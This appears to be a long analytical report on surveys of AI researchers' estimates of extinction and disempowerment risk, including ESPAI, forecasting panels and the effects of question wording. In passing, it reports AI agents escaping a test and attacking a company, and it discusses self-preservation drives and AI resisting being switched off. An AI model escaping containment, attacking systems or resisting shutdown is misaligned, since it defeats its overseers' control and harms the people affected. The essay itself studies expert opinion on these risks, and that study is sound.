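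Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She says a handful of people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. To address the bias, she suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. If people who reply only for a large sum gave lower estimates, that would be good evidence that the usual respondents are more worried than AI researchers as a whole.

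### The 2019 survey

Two samples from much the same population can differ by more than one might expect from the arithmetic above. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues drew on the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 editions, but its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in those editions.

The 2019 survey defined HLMI differently, so the gap can't be attributed to who replied. Any bias from who replied could also run in either direction, since nobody has shown that the 2019 sample was more representative. Still, the field's median could plausibly be 2% if ESPAI's respondents are more worried than their colleagues.

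A median estimate of 2% for literal extinction would make little difference to the argument about the statement. Under the threshold model, a researcher who gave that estimate would expect 166 million deaths. She would sign if her threshold were 50 million expected deaths, but not if it were 300 million. That median would weaken the claim that the field sees a danger much less than the claim that the signatories' alarm is typical.

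### Groups that already care

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders of groups working on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question is close to ESPAI's 100-year question. The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

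The lowest answer anyone at the summit gave was 5%, which was the median answer in the 2023 ESPAI. This is to be expected, because people who think the danger is negligible don't usually work on preventing it, and even fewer are invited to such an event. The organisers cautioned that the sample probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve attention.

The audience at a talk on AI risk can be more worried than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of a Harvard event's audience to a version of ESPAI's AI-advances question, asked before the event began. The mean was 50.5%, about three times the 2023 mean of 16.2% among AI researchers, and the median answer was in the band from 40% to 60%. The audience had chosen to come to a talk on existential risk from AI. The survey also took place more than two years after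 ESPAI, added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands instead of a blank box. These differences in timing, wording and format probably account for some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it.

Both results illustrate what happens when a group forms around a concern, as a list of signatories does, but neither is evidence about AI researchers in general.

### A panel of experts and forecasters

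The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panel's overall medians come from the Greek news site Insider.gr, which draws on a Bloomberg article:

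| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' 5% by 2100 happens to equal ESPAI's 2023 median, but the two figures are for different events. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic that killed a billion people, that would count for the panel, though it would not be extinction. ESPAI's question also covers a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, which the panel's does not. The only safe inference is that the panel's median expert can't consistently put literal extinction by AI this century above 5%, and probably puts it well below that.

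The superforecasters were about half as worried as the experts, a much smaller gap than in the institute's 2022 tournament, where the question was about extinction. They don't seem to dismiss harm from AI. They gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

The experts' forecasts also depend heavily on how fast they think AI will progress. Their median for 2100 is 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories. This may explain part of the gap between the panel and the laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement, even if both groups agree about what very advanced AI would do.

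### Laboratories and universities

Surveys based on publications probably include too few researchers from those laboratories. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers at the leading companies are likely to be under-represented in its 2024 sample, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it draws on. If laboratory researchers are more worried than the rest, ESPAI's median is lower than it would be for all AI researchers.

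*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some evidence that they think differently. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven from the leading companies, four who had left such companies and nine from universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

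Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. Academics were also more sceptical that AI would cause explosive growth in its own abilities. The interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction, so the two groups disagreed about an earlier step in the argument for extinction risk. Someone who doubts that explosive growth will happen has one less reason to fear extinction, but may have others.

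The participants' explanations for the divide are relevant to who signs statements. A doctoral student said that raising such scenarios in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies described regular conversations on the subject, encouraged by their leaders. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The more sceptical ones pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they want to impress investors.

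If this is right, an academic's missing signature may partly reflect embarrassment, while a company researcher signs among colleagues who welcome the view. Both effects should be weaker in an anonymous survey. ESPAI found the same median for academics and people in industry in 2023, but its "industry" group covers every kind of company, so a difference at the few leading laboratories could easily go undetected.

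The interviews are weak evidence of how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, an acceptance rate of 14%, close to ESPAI's. But they chose whom to invite, and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. They deliberately looked for contrarians and make no claim about a consensus. Krueger also has a public position. He runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now".

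### The estimates of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, named researchers publicly estimated the risk from AI, and readers saw these estimates far more often than any survey. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade in a post on X, where he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His "we" covers a broad group, but the estimate is his own.

Hubinger's view is also far from that of the panel's experts. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%, or 5% if progress is rapid. He puts the chance of a much worse event at 10% or more, in less than half the time. So a belief in rapid progress can't fully explain his alarm.

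Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous signatories, gives a lower figure. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". P(doom) is popular shorthand for the probability of doom, and people who use it often don't specify what counts as doom or by when. If Hinton meant something like ESPAI's extinction-level outcome at any time, his 10% matches the median answer of December 2024.

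Other estimates are higher or vaguer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, gave no number but now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

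The non-profit Palisade Research published 12 video interviews with current and former AI lab employees. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called an absurdly high number.

Palisade says its interviewees are unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The other estimates are unrepresentative in much the same way. Hubinger and Christiano specialise in safety, and an Anthropic employee who thinks the chance is 0.1% has little reason to post about it, and the press would not report it if he did.

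Two critics think it hardly matters whose estimates people collect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves" and that no validated method supports any estimate of existential risk from AI. One of them still advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable, because he objects to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general.

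If they are right, even a survey with a perfect response rate would give governments no reliable information about the danger itself. It would still show what researchers believe, which is what the signatories and their critics disagree about here.

### Matching the surveys to the statements

The surveys and statements of a given period are rarely about the same people. This table pairs each survey with the statement closest to it in time:

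| Survey | Median for the worst outcome it asked about | Nearest statement | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, summer 2022 | 5% (AI-advances question) | Pause letter, March 2023 | Mixed public, including many professors |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 5% (AI-advances question) | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Prominent scientists, company heads and other public figures |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 10% (AI-advances question) | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Mostly the general public |
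| Interviews, August to September 2025 | Not asked | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Mostly the general public |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Mostly the general public |
| Forecasting panel, May to June 2026 | 5% experts, 2.4% superforecasters | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies |

The London survey and the 2022 tournament would also sit closest to the extinction statement and the pause letter respectively.

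The extinction statement and the 2023 edition of ESPAI match best. They are five months apart, and the scientists who signed the statement belong to the field that AI Impacts surveyed. These signatories are similar in seniority to ESPAI's most cited respondents, who were about as worried as the full sample, so prominence alone doesn't seem to make researchers more worried.

Only people who agreed with the statement could sign it. The signatories who have published estimates of the risk put it well above the 2023 ESPAI median, with Hinton at about 10%, Bengio at 20% and Amodei at 25%. On that survey's general question, 38% of respondents gave at least 10% and about one in ten gave at least 25%, so these three would fall in the more worried part of the sample. Amodei's figure is the same as the median at the safety summit. Signatories who never published a number may be less worried than these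 three.

The scientists who signed the extinction statement most resemble ESPAI's senior authors in occupation. Their known estimates fall between those of the typical author and the typical safety leader.

"Pacing the Frontier" is a poorer match for the survey beside it, although only seven weeks separate them. The panel's experts expect slower progress than the laboratories' leaders do, while the signatories work in those laboratories and signed because they fear that progress will outrun human understanding. In those seven weeks, OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, so the panel might have given higher numbers in August than it did in June. The 11 current and former laboratory researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed are probably more like the signatories than anyone on the panel is, but nobody asked them for a probability.

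## How far the wording makes the number

Some critics doubt ESPAI's questions more than its sample. They suspect that most respondents had no estimate in mind before the survey, and that people tend to answer 5% when asked for the chance of something terrible but unlikely. If they are right, the median is weak evidence of whether researchers share the signatories' concern. The strength of this objection depends largely on which event the respondents were estimating and how far their answers moved when the question changed.

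### Extinction and disempowerment

The sentence published by the Center for AI Safety is about extinction alone, while ESPAI's direct questions also count permanent and severe disempowerment.

Grace widened the event on purpose. In the methods FAQ from AI Impacts, she explains that she is interested in futures that are "effectively the end of humanity", including those with survivors. That suits a study of how badly things could go, but it means nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Grace concedes that the share for literal extinction may be low, and adds that the word "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". One respondent might picture an engineered virus, and another an economy that no longer needs people.

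How respondents split their estimate between extinction and disempowerment can affect whether they would sign the statement. Of two respondents who answered 5%, one could have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and the other the reverse. Under the threshold model, the first expects 332 million deaths from extinction and the second 83 million, so with a threshold of 300 million, only the first would sign.

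The 2022 forecasting tournament suggests how much the choice of event can change an estimate, because the same people estimated the probability of both extinction from AI and an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' median for the catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, four times their median for extinction. The superforecasters' median for the catastrophe was 2.13%, more than five times their median for extinction. These ratios may not apply to ESPAI's 5%, which combines extinction with disempowerment, because disempowerment is a different event from mass death. AI Impacts could find out how the 5% divides by asking for the two probabilities separately.

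Grace and colleagues found that answers to the general question about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to answers to the direct questions. They take this as a sign that respondents to the general question were mostly thinking of extinction or severe disempowerment. But this result doesn't help separate extinction from disempowerment.

The Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet used the same broad definition under a narrower name. According to Omni's news summary *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause "mänsklighetens undergång", the downfall of humanity, before 2050. The newspaper's definition included a permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought it low and the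 evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate. Someone who read only the headline phrase and the highest numbers would conclude that three professors expect everyone to be dead by 2050, but they may instead expect a loss of control that people survive.

### When the narrower event gets the higher number

In 2023, the median answer to the question about human inability to control AI was twice the median for the broader question about AI advances. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent was inconsistent.

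Rounding explains much of the difference. Hardly anyone gave a number between 5% and 10%, so the median had to be one or the other. The share answering 10% or more was four percentage points higher on the control question, which was enough to double the median. With groups of 1,321 and 661, chance alone would produce a gap in shares at least that large about one time in ten.

Chance may not be the whole explanation, though. In 2022 a different set of respondents also gave a higher mean on the control question (20.5%) than on the AI-advances question (15.7%), although neither gap is conclusive by itself. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The control question may invite this error because "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is a more specific cause than "future AI advances."

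A larger effect appears between the general question and the direct ones, which came at the end of the survey. The mean was 9% on the general question and 16.2% on the AI-advances question, which went to a random half of the same people. The general question should logically have drawn the higher number, because "extremely bad" includes extinction and disempowerment for anyone who considers both extremely bad, and because respondents had to assume for that question that HLMI would exist. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably reminded them that the future could be good or ordinary, while a question about one disaster kept their attention on it.

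The median was 5% on both questions, so it varied less than the mean. Across all four questions, the mean ranged from 9% to 19.4% and the median from 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. That is about a factor of two, which is too much variation to treat a change from 5% to 7% as meaningful, but far too little to make a negligible risk look serious.

### Two dates for almost the same event

Another part of ESPAI shows that a change of wording can matter far more. AI Impacts asked one random group when HLMI, which covers every *task*, would be feasible, and another group when "full automation of labor", which covers every *occupation*, would be feasible. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Each date is the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

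| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

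Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year. It gave others a year and asked for the probability. In 2023 the first group's forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

This matters for the risk estimates, because respondents should expect an AI disaster mainly after AI becomes very capable. The 100-year question covered the period up to 2123. A respondent who expects machines to master every task by 2047 would count 76 dangerous years in that period, while one who expects them to master every occupation by 2116 would count only seven. Yet the 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. Either most respondents had the earlier date in mind, or they did not connect their risk estimates with any date. The second would be worse for ESPAI,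 because it would mean that many people answered each question without drawing on a settled view of the future.

### One in thirty million

All of ESPAI's extinction questions ask for a percentage. The most striking evidence that the format matters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed members of the public in connection with its 2022 tournament. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including:

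- a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2)
- dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million)

It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The medians were:

| Group and format | Extinction from any cause | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
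| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' figure for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or from 166 million to fewer than 300 in expected deaths. The extinction statement would be absurd if the lower figure were right.

The graduates' median for AI hardly changed as a share of their median for all causes. It was two-fifths in the first format and half in the second. They seem to have had an opinion about how AI compares with other dangers, but no firm opinion about how large any of the dangers is.

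The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell from its result which one lowered the numbers. The examples went as low as one in ten million, which may have made answers of that size seem normal. Or the "1 in X" format may have lowered the numbers, since people mostly see it used for lotteries and freak accidents. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people the examples as percentages and others the "1 in X" format with no examples. A percentage box also influences answers, because it suggests a whole number between 0 and 100 and makes an answer like 0.0000033% awkward to enter.

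Grace and colleagues cite this result as an extreme example of a framing effect. They accept that their respondents might be similarly affected, though they expect training in AI and mathematics to make researchers less susceptible. In the FAQ, Grace gives further reasons to doubt that researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny probability.

She argues first that a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would be very unlikely to arrive at 5%. This answers the suggestion that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it badly, but not the more worrying one that they had no number in mind and made one up from whatever was on the page. At least half of the graduates typed 2% or more in the first survey, and at least half gave 1 in 30 million or less in the second. Unless those halves barely overlapped, many graduates gave a tiny number in the second survey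 after giving one in the first that was too large to be a rounded version of it.

Grace also asks what the higher answers would mean. If 5% stands for something under 1%, then perhaps 10% stands for less than 2%, and it is unclear what to make of the people who answered 50%. This is a better argument, because a single rounding habit can't easily explain the whole spread of answers. It is weaker against the idea that people used percentages to express how worried they were, with 5% for "unlikely but possible" and 50% for "very worried".

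She also replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it would remain an open question whether the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. She would also expect people who think hard about AI risk to come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. That last point is weak, because people who think a lot about AI risk also spend time with others who discuss it in percentages.

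The superforecasters offer a rough check on which format to trust, because they are practised in telling small probabilities such as 0.1% and 1% apart. The check isn't independent, since they also answered in percentages. Their 0.38% is about 1 in 260. ESPAI's 5% is 13 times higher than that, while the graduates' second answer, 1 in 30 million, is more than 100,000 times lower.

On a question that didn't ask for a probability, more than 30% of ESPAI respondents said that a catastrophe caused by an AI system with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. It is hard to believe that they would say so about something they thought was a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president. The 5% figure may depend heavily on the answer format, but the concern behind it probably doesn't.

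### "How much should we worry?"

The best-known criticism of ESPAI's wording appeared soon after the 2023 results, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article quotes several researchers who thought the survey leaned towards alarm, two of whom had been invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it.

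Dietterich said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to assuming that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and thought that almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions. The general question does require that assumption, but the three direct questions don't, and a respondent who thought HLMI impossible could type 0%. The means on the direct questions were higher than on the general one, so the assumption can't have produced the worrying numbers.

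His broader complaint, that asking about extinction promotes the idea of it, has some support in the data, since the mean was higher when extinction was the subject of the question rather than an example. Grace replies in the FAQ that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up even as an example. That should have reduced any impression that the survey was about the end of the world, at least for the first extinction question.

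Van Erven complained that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction and did not say what the AI could do or when. He called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that distracts from urgent present problems. More detail would probably make the answers easier to interpret, but it might not lower them. The control question came closest to naming a mechanism, and it received the highest estimates.

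Other critics in the article pointed to the survey's funding and to gaps in its sample. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources where they do the most good and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had. However, ESPAI's most-cited respondents gave much the same answers as the rest.

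Grace told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She added that she had written a long case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ she says that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then bias the survey to please the funders. Her reply addresses the incentive to distort the answers but does not fully address the choice of subject, since a funder with no interest in extinction would probably have paid for a different questionnaire.

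Dietterich also doubted that respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace would probably agree, since she calls the answers rough estimates herself. The critics did not have a better-worded question that produced a lower number from AI researchers, so they gave reasons to suspect an exaggeration but did not measure one.

AI Impacts could measure part of the wording's effect with a control question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, two critics of such forecasts remark that governments don't worry much about extinction through alien invasion. If ESPAI's respondents also had to give a percentage for aliens, and the median was 1% or 2%, that would suggest a good part of the 5% for AI comes from the format. If nearly everyone answered 0%, the critics' suspicion about the format would look much weaker.

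### A catastrophe of a different size

News reports on the risk from AI often put ESPAI's numbers, or those of individual scientists, beside estimates of much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and elsewhere ran a Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated 24 risks, from false information to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, over the five years to late 2030.

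The experts spread their probabilities over a scale of harm with five levels. The top three, with some of the thresholds, were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Any one kind of harm was enough to qualify, and a catastrophe could also be intangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. As described, the scale has no level that covers a loss of $50 billion, so an expert who expected one would have had to choose a level that didn't fit.

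On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

The event in the MIT study is far smaller than the one in ESPAI. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Yet the mean of 21.5% is only slightly above the 19.4% on ESPAI's control question. The MIT estimates cover only five years, which should lower the number, and the two groups of experts are different. Still, the similar numbers fit the critics' suspicion that people use much the same part of the percentage scale whatever they are estimating.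 An expert who spreads probability over five levels and doesn't want to rule any out may well put 5% or 10% on the last one.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds at one level may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on money because it is easy to count, and that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line, which the team uses only as a reference point.

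They are less careful when they cite other people's figures. In their introduction, they write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV set the MIT result beside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. It introduced the MIT figure with the words "Not all estimates are that alarming" and gave it as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The two percentages are the same, but the harm in the MIT figure could consist entirely of financial losses.

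The second 10% is also wrong as a summary. It is the level that 18 risks each reached or passed. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which was 21.5%. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but they aren't, because an AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts' answers therefore imply a figure above 21.5%, but nobody asked them for it.

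## Whether widely spread estimates can count as agreement

Changing a question's wording can raise or lower the answers, but people who read the same wording still answer very differently. In 2023, the middle half of the answers to ESPAI's AI-advances question spanned 19 percentage points. Whether researchers this far apart can be in agreement depends on the claim in question.

### Agreeing on a claim and agreeing on a number

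People usually call a claim a scientific consensus when nearly all experts affirm it. For example, researchers who have counted climate scientists' views find that the great majority say humans are warming the planet. Climate scientists differ on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, but that doesn't undermine their agreement that humans are responsible.

Consensus can also mean that experts give similar numbers. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% or so depending on which past accidents the insurer uses.

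The surveys give some support to a consensus that the risk from AI is not negligible, but how much support depends on the threshold for "negligible". In December 2024, about three-quarters of the answers to ESPAI's direct questions were above one in a hundred, but respondents split evenly on whether the risk was at least one in ten.

Three-quarters is well short of the near-unanimity among climate scientists. A low enough threshold would produce a bigger majority, but a risk of, say, one in a million would not justify a global priority.

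Respondents also gave only a number. They didn't affirm any of these claims, and someone else decided whether the number was negligible. A researcher who typed 2% might have meant "almost certainly not".

AI experts clearly have no consensus on how likely extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and a quarter put it at 12% or higher. Even after months of debate, the higher figure was 48 times the lower one.

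### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

A list of answers shows how far apart people's estimates are, but not how sure each person is. In a hypothetical example, researchers in two groups of ten each estimate the probability of catastrophe, then say what that estimate might be after another year of studying the question.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | All ten say 5% | 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% |
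| Where each estimate might end up | Anywhere from 0.5% to 40% | Within a point or two of today's answer |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 5% | 17.5% |

Suppose all ten members of Group A put the risk of extinction at 5% but are unsure of that number, while the members of Group B give widely different estimates and are each sure of their own. A survey that collected only the estimates would show complete agreement in Group A and deep disagreement in Group B. The disagreement in Group B is real, but the members of Group A mainly agree that they don't know, and one discovery could move all ten of them to 40%.

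People who share a view can also give widely spread answers. Someone in Group A might answer 1% on Monday and 20% on Friday, since both are within the range she considers possible. Ten people who share her view could give answers much like Group B's.

A short calculation shows how one person can have good reasons for very different answers. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe requires three things: AI becomes powerful enough, it has harmful goals, and nobody stops it. For each of these, she can't decide whether the chance is 10% or 90%. That gives eight equally likely combinations:

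- in one of them, all three chances are 90%, and the risk is 72.9%
- in three of them, two chances are 90%, and the risk is 8.1%
- in three of them, one chance is 90%, and the risk is 0.9%
- in one of them, no chance is 90%, and the risk is 0.1%

She should use the average risk, 12.5%, for a bet. But the risk is below 1% in half of the combinations, so she could also honestly say that it may well be tiny.

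In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates makes a similar point about a real estimate, warning that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

ESPAI's respondents gave a single number for each direct question, so their answers could reflect firm disagreement, shared doubt or a mixture of the two. AI Impacts could tell these apart by also asking for a range, or by asking the same people again a few months later.

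### Two clusters of belief

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether the spread in estimates comes from differences in what experts think advanced AI will be like and in how well they know the arguments about its dangers. Field, who later led the interviews with laboratory and academic researchers, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied.

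The final sample was 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five of the statements formed two clusters, meaning that people who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others:

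| Statement | Cluster | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Controllable tool | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | Controllable tool | 37% |
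| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |

The first figure is 78% in Field's abstract. It is the best evidence in any of these surveys for consensus on a claim, because respondents affirmed the claim themselves. But the claim is weak, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction and "concerned" could mean anything from mildly interested to terrified.

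The clusters also overlap. The shares agreeing with the first and third statements add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks.

The same respondents disagreed about when we should build artificial general intelligence, which Field's survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% said soon, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never.

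Field suspects that many sceptics have not come across the main arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. For example, almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off.

In the paper's abstract, Field writes that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard of it, and the rest knew a little. Some respondents may also have known the idea without knowing its name, since about half expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much the same idea.

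Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that about 5% of the variation in one answer goes with the other. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance.

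The weak link between knowing the terms and worrying, like the similar one in ESPAI, doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms because of their jobs.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. This is evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of scepticism, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

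Field acknowledges that the sample was small, that only 87 people reached the last part, and that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also reports no probabilities, so the clusters can't show directly why one researcher answers 1% and another 40%.

### Eight weeks of debate

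*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, gave people much longer to hear the other side. The study recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and had them debate online in April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

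The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. During the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might explain the disagreement.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people left or almost no world economy. Unlike ESPAI's definition, it left out permanent disempowerment. These were the results:

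| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, a reason that had little to do with the debate.

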